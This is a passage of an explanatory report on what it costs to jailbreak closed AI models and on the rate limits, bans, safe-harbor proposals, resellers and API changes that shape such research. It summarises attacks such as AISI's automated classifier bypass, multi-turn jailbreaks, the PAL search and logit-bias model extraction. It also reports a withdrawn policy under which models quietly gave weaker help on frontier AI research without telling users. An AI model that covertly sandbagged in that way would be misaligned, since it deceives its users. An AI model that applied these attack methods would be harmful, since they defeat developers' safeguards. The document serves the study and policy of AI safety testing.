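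### The price assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools

The leaderboard's prices cover using the toolkit but not building it. The team had to collect and adapt the building blocks, write software to combine them, and prepare the 360 requests, some of which outside experts reviewed. It also built the graders, which five of its red-teamers checked by labeling responses. If each of the 11 technical contributors listed in the report spent a month on the project at the penetration tester's salary used earlier, their time would cost about $115,000, nearly 2,000 times the $58 price for Grok 4.5.

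A criminal would not need all of this. Someone who wants answers to three questions can stop once they have them, without showing that the method works on 75% of a long list. Many of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI estimates in its launch post that a person could find some of them in about 15 minutes. The price for an attacker without the toolkit could therefore be higher or lower than FAR.AI's figure. Timm and colleagues recommend using their prices to compare models, and say they are not absolute prices for such attackers.

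### One attack, very different models

Other studies have also found large differences between models. The attack that Young repeated on ten models in December 2025 succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests against six of them and on 42% to 78% against the other four. Size did not predict resistance. The attack succeeded on every request against both Gemma3 12B, the smallest model in the study, and Mistral Large 3, which has 56 times as many parameters.

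The method was eight months old by then and had succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in its original tests on GPT-4 and two other models. Many developers had apparently not made it much harder to use since. But Young did not test the closed flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the study provides little evidence about the best-protected services.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers 15 closed models. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Attacks that continued over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. Testing only single-message attacks would have made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look much safer. Against Claude Opus 4.5, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time and longer ones 11.16%. Against GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%.

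Both studies found that reasoning can make a model harder to attack. In Young's tests, attacks succeeded 97% of the time on Kimi K2 and 42% of the time on the version that reasons before answering. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of longer attacks by about 45 percentage points.

Reasoning also increases the cost of each query, since the attacker pays for the extra tokens. On Opus 5.5, a long answer of 5,000 tokens costs about 7.4 times as much as the short one used earlier. When the success rate falls from 97% to 42%, the attacker needs 2.3 times as many attempts per success. If both changes applied to the same attack, the price per success would rise about 17-fold. Any developer that charges for reasoning by the token gets part of this protection automatically, though ordinary customers pay the higher price too.

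### Experts need more time

AISI measures the difficulty of an attack by the hours its own experts need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Some companies have invested most heavily in safeguards against this kind of misuse.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies gives the times behind that comparison. AISI's team broke the earlier model in about ten minutes and the later one in just over seven hours. At the penetration tester's rate of $60 an hour, the labor would cost about $10 for the earlier model and $420 for the later one. These amounts exclude the two years the team had already spent learning how to attack such systems.

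The increase also depends on what the team already knew. It broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a public attack, while the seven hours for the later model may include time spent finding a new one. Some of the 40-fold increase could therefore come from the later model's resistance to that particular attack, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the change a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But it compares only two models, and other models from the same period were much easier to break. Davies reports that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A single model could take about five hours to break for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones.

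Davies attributes the improvement mainly to investment in safeguards. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes a similar finding from AISI's report, that the differences usually depend on "how much company effort and resource" went into the defenses. Without that investment, a more capable model may be almost as cheap to attack as the one it replaces.

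As of late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of harmful requests, and doesn't apply FAR.AI's fixed threshold of 75%.

### An automated attack for $330

In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack on two of the best-protected services. AISI's post *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten these classifiers without starting from human examples.

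Against Anthropic's system, the average score on a set of harmful biology questions rose from 0% to 25.5%, and then to 68% after the team improved how it asked the questions. The average against OpenAI's classifier was 75.6%. These scores measure the share of expected technical details in the answers, so they are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's 75% threshold, which counts requests. But Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty program.

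The queries were unusually cheap, costing 0.05 cents each against Anthropic's system and about half that against OpenAI's. At 1.4 cents each, the price of a short Opus 5.5 query, 660,000 queries would cost $9,240.

The $330 is a poor estimate of what an outsider would pay, for three reasons. AISI used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and it says an ordinary account sending so many flagged requests would probably have lost access. The attack took months to develop. It defeated only the classifier, so the team needed a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to get past the main model's refusals. AISI says this second kind is much easier to find.

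A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. Four weeks at the penetration tester's salary would cost about $9,600, or 29 times the query bill. If one person had invented the attack in three months, the labor would have cost about $31,000. The paper has six authors, so the actual cost was probably higher.

AISI withheld the code, the successful attack text and some other details to make the method harder to copy. This keeps the cost of repeating the attack closer to the cost of inventing it. However, outside university researchers cannot easily check the result or test the same attack on a new system.

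Automation may nevertheless have made these defenses cheaper to break. Participants in Anthropic's public contest a year earlier found one universal jailbreak, and their time would be worth $222,000 at $60 an hour. An automated attack costs a lot to develop, but its owner can then reuse it for the price of the queries, at least until the model's developer blocks it. Both companies have since added protections against this particular attack.

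### Do jailbroken answers keep their quality?

A successful jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model's answers worse. Researchers call this drop in quality the "jailbreak tax". It can occur because the model has to process the jailbreak and the question at the same time. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much jailbreaks lower a model's score, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. To get as many correct answers as without a jailbreak, an attacker would therefore have to ask Haiku about 49% more questions and Opus about 8% more.

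The loss also depended on the type of task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. Jailbreaks that added more text to a request tended to cause larger losses. In a preliminary test of a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%.

Even a small loss can matter in a long project. In the earlier 20-step example, the chance of finishing with an unguarded model was 36%. If a jailbreak lowers the success rate of each step by 7.7%, that chance falls to about 7%. The example allows no retries, but someone who can recognize a wrong answer and ask again would lose much less.

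Zhu and colleagues used AISI's method to produce a jailbreak against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. On four of the five models they tested, it was among the jailbreaks that reduced answer quality the least. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 2% of its score. Of 25 harmful biology requests, between 92% and 100% got past the latest classifier, depending on the model. That test judged each exchange separately, so it did not measure whether Anthropic would have noticed the attack from the account's overall traffic.

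All four authors work at Anthropic, but the result is unfavorable to the company, which makes deliberate bias in its favor less likely. They tested only Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so a less careful attacker would probably get worse answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make dangerous answers much less useful.

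### "Very expensive to produce"

Anthropic has said it aims to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce". Months of work by specialists are very expensive, even if the query bill is only $330. AISI notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have little time and money and would struggle to build such an attack. An attack probably takes them far more time and money now than it did when a public jailbreak worked in ten minutes.

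Attackers can also choose an easier target. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 on Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 on Claude Fable 5. If both models can give the help an attacker needs, the extra protection on Claude only leads the attacker to use Grok instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues for a shared minimum standard for this reason, and says the defenses needed to meet it are already public and in use at other companies.

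The same difference in price affects what universities can usefully study. A group with a few hundred dollars and a suitable toolkit could still find universal jailbreaks in two of the four flagship models, but FAR.AI has already reported hundreds of them. Research on the better-protected models is more likely to produce new results. The queries for attacking those models may still cost only a few hundred dollars, but the attacks take months of skilled work and far more blocked requests than an ordinary account can send.

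## Can rate limits, bans and closed releases shut researchers out?

Even with enough time and money, a researcher can attack a closed model only as long as its developer allows it. Rate limits slow a study, and an account ban can end it. Some models are unavailable to most researchers at any price.

### Rate limits cost time

A rate limit sets a minimum duration for a study:

minimum time = number of queries ÷ queries allowed per minute

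AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. Sending them would take 165 minutes at 4,000 queries a minute, or about nine days at 50 a minute. The table applies these two rate limits, chosen only as examples, to other studies described earlier.

| Study | Queries to the target | Time at 4,000 a minute | Time at 50 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young's replication on ten models | 31,208 | 8 minutes | 10 hours |
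| FAR.AI's first round of tests on one model | 60,000 | 15 minutes | 20 hours |
| AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | 165 minutes | 9 days |
| Copying the final layer of babbage | Under 40 million | Up to 7 days | Up to 18 months |

Even at the lower limit, an ordinary jailbreak study takes less than a day. Waiting nine days is inconvenient, but the script can run unattended. Only an attack that needs tens of millions of queries is impractical.

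The formula assumes that the researcher can send many queries at once, but in some attacks each query depends on the answer to the previous one. If each answer takes two seconds, such an attack can send only 30 queries a minute, so a limit of 50 a minute would not slow it. Sending 660,000 queries would take about 15 days.

Limits are a bigger problem for people who study chat websites instead of APIs. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether chatbots give different health advice to different kinds of patients. An API was a poor substitute for the website, because the website may adjust its answers to a user's location, cookies or earlier conversations. But terms of service, rate limits and software that detects automated visitors restricted large-scale testing on the website. The team ended up publishing a description of these obstacles.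 It gives no figures for the rate limits, so it is hard to tell how much they restricted testing by themselves.

### Flagged queries have a second price

An API charges about the same for a harmless query and a harmful one of the same length. The harmful one may also set off a safeguard and put the account at risk. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, separated these two costs:

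total cost = all queries × price per query + flagged queries × expected loss per flag

The expected loss per flag is the chance that a flag leads to a ban, multiplied by what the ban would cost the researcher.

Suppose a study sends 5,000 short queries at 1.4 cents each, for a total of $70, and the provider flags 1,000 of them. Each flag has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a ban, and a ban wastes two weeks of work, worth $4,800 at the penetration tester's rate of $60 an hour. The expected loss from bans is 48 cents per flag, or $480 in total, nearly seven times the API bill.

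In this example, a flag costs about 34 times as much as a query. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a ratio of about 1,000 may be realistic when flags are likely to lead to measures such as account termination. At that ratio, each flag would cost $14 and the 1,000 flags $14,000.

The formula is less accurate for very large attacks, because an account can only be closed once. If a provider flagged half of 660,000 queries, the formula would give an expected loss of $158,400 under the same assumptions. But an account with a one-in-10,000 risk of closure per flag would last about 10,000 flags on average, so the study would almost certainly stop long before it reached 330,000. AISI avoided this problem because its accounts were exempt from bans.

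Assuming a fixed risk per flag is also too simple, because a company can look at an account's traffic as a whole. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on fooling classifiers, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may then slow the account, block it or have a person review it. At 1.4 cents each, 300 queries cost $4.20, so a researcher could lose an account before spending $5.

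Debenedetti and colleagues measured existing attacks on an image classifier and found that between 50% and 84% of the queries were of a kind that a security system would flag. They recommend that papers report the number of flagged queries as well as the total, so that readers can calculate the overall loss themselves, since the loss per flag differs between services. For a university, the number of flagged queries may be more useful than the total because it helps show whether an ordinary account could have completed the study.

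### What do the rules allow?

A company's terms of service may forbid the research altogether. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies as of March 2024. They found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the published research on model flaws, including jailbreaks. The companies could close a researcher's account or take legal action. The team found evidence of an appeals process at only three companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney) and of explanations for enforcement decisions at only two (Google and Inflection).

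Services that resell access can add their own conditions. OpenRouter sells models from many developers through a single account. Its policy page *Red Teaming* forbids jailbreaking and similar tests without prior approval, because most developers' terms do not support them. Applicants must describe the research, the models, the types of attack and the expected timeline. Approval usually takes five business days, and OpenRouter can refuse. Anyone who tests without approval risks losing access to particular models or to the whole platform.

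Five days is a short delay for a half-year project. The application is harder to write for exploratory work, since a researcher looking for a new kind of attack cannot fully describe it in advance.

Some providers also check their customers' identities. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reported that Anthropic may ask for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie for certain Claude capabilities. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores them. Anthropic doesn't accept student cards or employee badges, so academics need a document such as a passport or driver's license. Most can meet this requirement easily, but it means they can't stay anonymous to the company whose models they are testing.

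Data retention can also hinder researchers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and block jailbreaks. A group developing an attack over several months would therefore have exposed its unfinished work to Anthropic, which might have fixed the flaw before the group could measure it. An early fix benefits the public, but the group may lose its paper. Paying for a service that stores nothing may not keep the work private either. OpenRouter warns that some safety classifiers check prompts during processing and can flag them even if nobody stores them.

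### Who has lost an account?

Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers did or why the companies suspended their accounts.

The safe-harbor paper describes only one case in any detail, and it concerned copyright, not a jailbreak. The artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and published the results with the scientist Gary Marcus. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. According to the paper, suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this account comes partly from the person affected.

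These cases show that suspensions happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many researchers ran similar tests and kept their accounts. Longpre and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's enforcement against researchers as often lax.

Published attack studies do not settle the question either, because a group that lost its account halfway through may have had nothing to publish. The safe-harbor paper leaves out people who avoided safety research for fear of the consequences. Its authors acknowledge that they and the colleagues they consulted had all chosen to do such research.

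Fear of a ban can change research even if bans are rare. An academic may use the same account for several projects, and a ban would stop all of them. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who might choose milder attacks, wait to see what happens to others, or share a finding only with close contacts. A group that avoids the most serious flaws to protect its account may still run a cheap study, but the results are less useful.

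### Why companies enforce these rules

Companies have good reasons to watch for attacks and stop them. They can see the text of a request and the account it came from, but they usually can't tell whether the person wants to write a paper or build a weapon, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher.

Bans also help protect a model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so the company also uses monitoring to shut down attacks that succeed. If every self-described researcher were exempt from monitoring, an attacker would only have to get past the classifiers. Anthropic adds that its 30-day storage rule has real drawbacks with customers, which suggests that it expects the rule to improve security.

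The purpose of a request can matter more than its content. Anthropic classes hacking, penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) as "high-risk dual use". Criminals do these things, but security professionals also do them every day with the owner's permission. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the whole category until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". This mostly affects people who want to use the model as a security tool, but people who test the model itself face the same problem.

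Publishing a jailbreak's full method can also create a risk, because it can make the same flaw more severe on Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The scale has four parts: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for ease of finding. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted person reports in confidence, can score zero on that part. AISI reduced the risk by withholding its code.

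Longpre and colleagues respond that strict enforcement may discourage academics more than criminals. Academics publish under their own names and have a lot to lose, while criminals have little reason to respect the terms. If only the academics stop, the flaws remain and fewer honest people look for them.

Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on what the researcher is testing. A detailed answer about making a pathogen could do great harm if the person asking turned out to be lying. A company has much less reason to ban someone for collecting answers that show political bias or copy a frame from a film, because those answers could not do such harm.

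### Protection from lawsuits and from suspension

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for the research.

According to the team's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a company can keep the first promise, of legal protection, and still impose rate limits or close an account, because it doesn't need a court to do either. For a doctoral student whose thesis depends on access to a model, a suspension may be a more immediate threat than a lawsuit.

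The legal risk in the United States comes mainly from two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits for accessing a computer without authorization, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them for bypassing the technical protection of copyrighted works. It is uncertain whether either law covers a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues note that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged in its defense that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A company's promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges, because the government decides whether to bring them. In 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports doubts that the policy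 covers all research on AI.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves the right to decide what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because a company with that right could withdraw its protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

The technical safe harbor is harder to design. A court can judge a researcher's conduct after the fact, when the evidence is available. A company that exempts an account from suspension has to decide earlier, and if it makes a mistake, it cannot take back a dangerous answer. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways around this:

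- Universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could approve researchers and give them access through traceable accounts. The approving organization would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.
- Companies could keep control of access but publish their criteria, answer applications by a deadline and let an independent body review suspensions.

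A university that vouches for its researchers takes on some of the developer's risk, and it would need people who can judge a proposal to attack a model. Many universities already have committees that review experiments on people, so the task is not entirely new. The second option is easier for companies to accept, but a researcher may lose weeks waiting for an appeal to be decided.

A year later, a larger group developed the proposal in *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on another's. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a narrower protection, only for researchers and auditors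 who follow established good practice, to avoid leaving nobody liable when testing causes harm.

### Have AI developers adopted these protections?

The 2024 proposal had some effect before it was published. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, already allowed adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise. In June 2026, OpenAI's general page for reporting vulnerabilities encouraged good-faith research and referred readers to separate bug bounty rules for details.

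In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of terms (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and support researchers who face legal action from a third party. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, co-wrote the 2025 paper.

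The terms offer more legal protection than technical protection. An exemption from the terms of service could remove a reason for a ban, but HackerOne's announcement does not promise that accounts will stay open. The protection also covers only systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. A bank whose chatbot runs on Claude could presumably authorize tests of its own chatbot, but it could not authorize tests on Anthropic's behalf.

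HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer but listed no AI developer among the adopters of the terms. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside testing, and neither company responded to its request for comment. OpenAI selects the members of its network of testers, commissions their work and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

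In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened another channel, a HackerOne program through which researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. This is useful for outsiders, but reporting a jailbreak there does not by itself protect the account used to find it.

### Models that money cannot buy

Unlike a ban, which affects one researcher at a time, a restricted release excludes nearly everyone. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity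 and the life sciences.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), OpenAI was also asked to restrict the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, but by July it was selling versions of the model at list prices.

A university group can still attack Fable and test its safeguards, but it has no version without safeguards for comparison. To measure the jailbreak tax, for example, a researcher needs to know how well the model would have answered without the jailbreak. Anthropic's own staff could find this out, and an approved partner might be able to. Most academics could use only harmless questions that the guarded model answers anyway.

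The public version can also be harder to study than it looks. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers who ignored these notices would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a commentary on a *Wired* report, describes a policy under which Anthropic's new models would recognize requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After widespread criticism, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. While it was hidden, a researcher in that field could not have known whether a weak answer was due to the model's limits or the company's policy.

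### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Government action can also cut off access to a model that is already on sale. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

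The cause was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Amazon had apparently told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was said to have discussed the matter with US officials.

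Anthropic disputed that the finding justified the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the public has mainly Anthropic's side of the argument.

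The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

The suspension delayed research, and in the meantime Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Tests of Fable 5 from before and after the suspension therefore cover different systems, even though the underlying model has the same name. A group that had started in the first three days would have had to begin again or report two sets of results.

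The order's terms would have been especially hard on universities. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have restored access for Americans within hours, but a research group in Boston or California might then have had to exclude some of its own doctoral students. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' identities. Anthropic's existing identity check would not be enough alone, because it accepts driver's licenses, which do not generally prove nationality.

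The episode may also make researchers and companies more cautious about reporting flaws. Because of the Amazon team's finding, all of the product's users lost access to it, which most people who report a jailbreak would neither expect nor want. One case is not enough to show whether governments will react this way again.

### What happens when researchers buy access elsewhere?

Some researchers cannot get direct access to closed models because of where they live. OpenAI does not offer direct API access in China, Russia, Iran and some other places, and Anthropic does not allow sales in regions it does not support. Other researchers cannot afford the prices or use the payment systems. Unofficial resellers now serve these customers, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Real Money, Fake Models* whether the resellers deliver the models they advertise.

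The team calls these services "shadow APIs". A shadow API sells access to a well-known closed model through the reseller's own account, gets around the developer's regional restrictions, and does not publicly document where it sends requests. OpenRouter does not count as one because it discloses where it sends them.

Zhang and colleagues first examined papers from two major conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched other public code for the same web addresses and found 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them. At least 116 of those papers had passed peer review. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the team finished its paper.

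The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services. They sent each model questions chosen to distinguish between models and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For instance, requests for GPT-5 on two of the services produced answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Three other combinations matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version.

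This method cannot prove which model was running, but in the team's tests on services it had set up itself, the method wrongly flagged an honest service only 3% of the time. If every service had been honest, that error rate would have produced fewer than one false flag on average across the 24 combinations, so chance is a poor explanation for the 11 that were flagged. The result applies only to the three services tested, and the other 14 may be better or worse.

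The differences were large enough to change a study's conclusions. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. One jailbreak attack on the same model scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness on the official service and about 0.67 on the resellers, so a researcher using a reseller would have concluded that the model was safer than it was. An attack on GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 on one reseller and 0.02 on the official service, so the error can go in either direction, although both scores are very low.

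For attack research, such errors can defeat the purpose of the study. A developer may be unable to reproduce a reported jailbreak because the attack never reached the developer's model. Another group may spend weeks trying to repeat a result that came from an unknown system. Using a reseller puts the whole project at risk to save part of the API bill, which is usually a small part of the full cost.

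Zhang and colleagues do not consider using a shadow API misconduct in itself, since some researchers have no official way to buy access. They recommend that authors name the service they used and, where possible, check which model produced the responses.

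## What is lost when an API returns less information?

A researcher with an official account and the right model may still learn less from each query than researchers did in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI and Google have stopped returning log probabilities from some of their most capable models, and Anthropic has dropped a feature that let customers write the opening words of Claude's reply. These changes do not appear in price lists because providers charge by the token, regardless of how much information a response reveals.

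### How much can one answer show?

If an attack either works or fails, each result carries at most one bit of information, and less when one outcome is more likely than the other. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits, so a researcher learns least per query early in a project, when almost every attack fails.

Suppose an attack works half the time, and a researcher wants to know whether new wording raises this to 55%. The usual formula for comparing two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is:

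trials per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (the power). The test therefore needs roughly 1,600 trials of each version, which cost about $45 in total at 1.4 cents per query. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many trials and costs about $175.

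With log probabilities, two queries might be enough for the comparison. If the first token of the reply determines whether the model complies, the log probability of a compliant opening would rise from −0.69 to −0.60, and the comparison would cost 2.8 cents. A search that makes 100 such comparisons would cost $2.80 with log probabilities and about $4,500 without them.

Log probabilities are less useful on models that reason before they answer. The probability of the first visible token depends on the reasoning before it, which differs from run to run. If the reasoning leads to a refusal in half the runs and to compliance in the other half, the probability of a compliant opening will be close to 0% or 100% each time, and the researcher gets only about one bit per query. Returning log probabilities from current models would therefore only partly restore what researchers could once do with them.

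### A jailbreak search priced on returned scores

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak search that relied on the log probabilities OpenAI's API returned at the time. The search looks for text to add to a prompt so that the target is likely to begin its reply with chosen compliant words. At each step, an open-weight "proxy" model narrows 128 candidates to 32, and the search uses the target's log probabilities to pick the best of these.

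The API returned only the five most likely tokens, which often did not include the compliant words. The team could still work out a missing word's probability with a second query, using logit bias to push the word into the top five. Doing this for every token of a typical 18-token target would take 36 queries per candidate, or 1,152 per step, so a budget of 25,000 queries would allow only 21 steps. To save queries, the team dropped a candidate as soon as the model's reply differed from the target words.

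PAL succeeded 74% of the time against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 58% for the best earlier black-box method. It cost an average of $0.88 per success, about half as much as the earlier method. The attacker also has to run the proxy model, and OpenAI's bill does not include that cost.

The difference was larger on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with stronger resistance to jailbreaks. The earlier method, which works from text alone, succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 26% for a random search guided by the model's scores and 48% for PAL. The methods also differ in other ways, so the scores may not explain the whole gap.

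The search costs $0.88 only if the service returns log probabilities. If a researcher had to estimate each one from 1,600 text replies, the same search would cost about $1,400. Few people would pay that when methods such as PAIR need only text, but those methods may find few successful attacks on a well-defended model.

### What changed after the 2024 extraction paper?

The attack by Carlini and colleagues, which measured a model's hidden dimension and copied its final layer, used both log probabilities and logit bias. The team also calculated how many queries the attack would need if the API returned less information. The last two columns of the table apply these results to the final layer of babbage, which would require recovering about 102 million scores.

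| What the API returns | Queries per score | Bits of precision per score | Queries to copy babbage's layer | Time at 10 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 | 26 million | 1 month |
| Top log probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 | 102 million | 4 months |
| Text only, most efficient method | 3.7 | 18.0 | 379 million | 14 months |
| Text only, binary search | 10.0 | 7.2 | 1 billion | 3 years |

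Dividing the precision by the number of queries gives the information gained per query. The first method gains 92 bits per query. Binary search, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions, gains 0.72. The more efficient text-only method gains almost 5, because each reply shows which of many tokens ranked highest.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs a tenth as much when the attacker can use logit bias and see log probabilities. Without that combination, measuring the hidden dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions would have cost about $10,000 instead of $1,000, and copying the whole layer of the Instruct version about $20,000 instead of an estimated $2,000. A company could still easily afford these prices, but many university groups could not. Every version of the attack needs logit bias, so removing that setting would block it.

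Removing logit bias would also hurt ordinary customers, who use it to control the form of a reply or to imitate fine-tuning. The paper therefore suggests several milder defenses. A provider could let customers ban tokens but not raise or lower their scores, or could forbid logit bias and log probabilities in the same request. It could also mislead attackers about the model's hidden dimension. The team made GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, look as if it had one of 1,024 by adding random values to its final layer.

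OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues say only that the changes are similar to the defenses they recommend, which prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Both companies continued to offer log probabilities on some models, and the larger restrictions came later.

### What do the three companies offer now?

The table shows the status of six outputs and controls in 2026, unless it gives another date. A dash means the status is unclear.

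| Output or control | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
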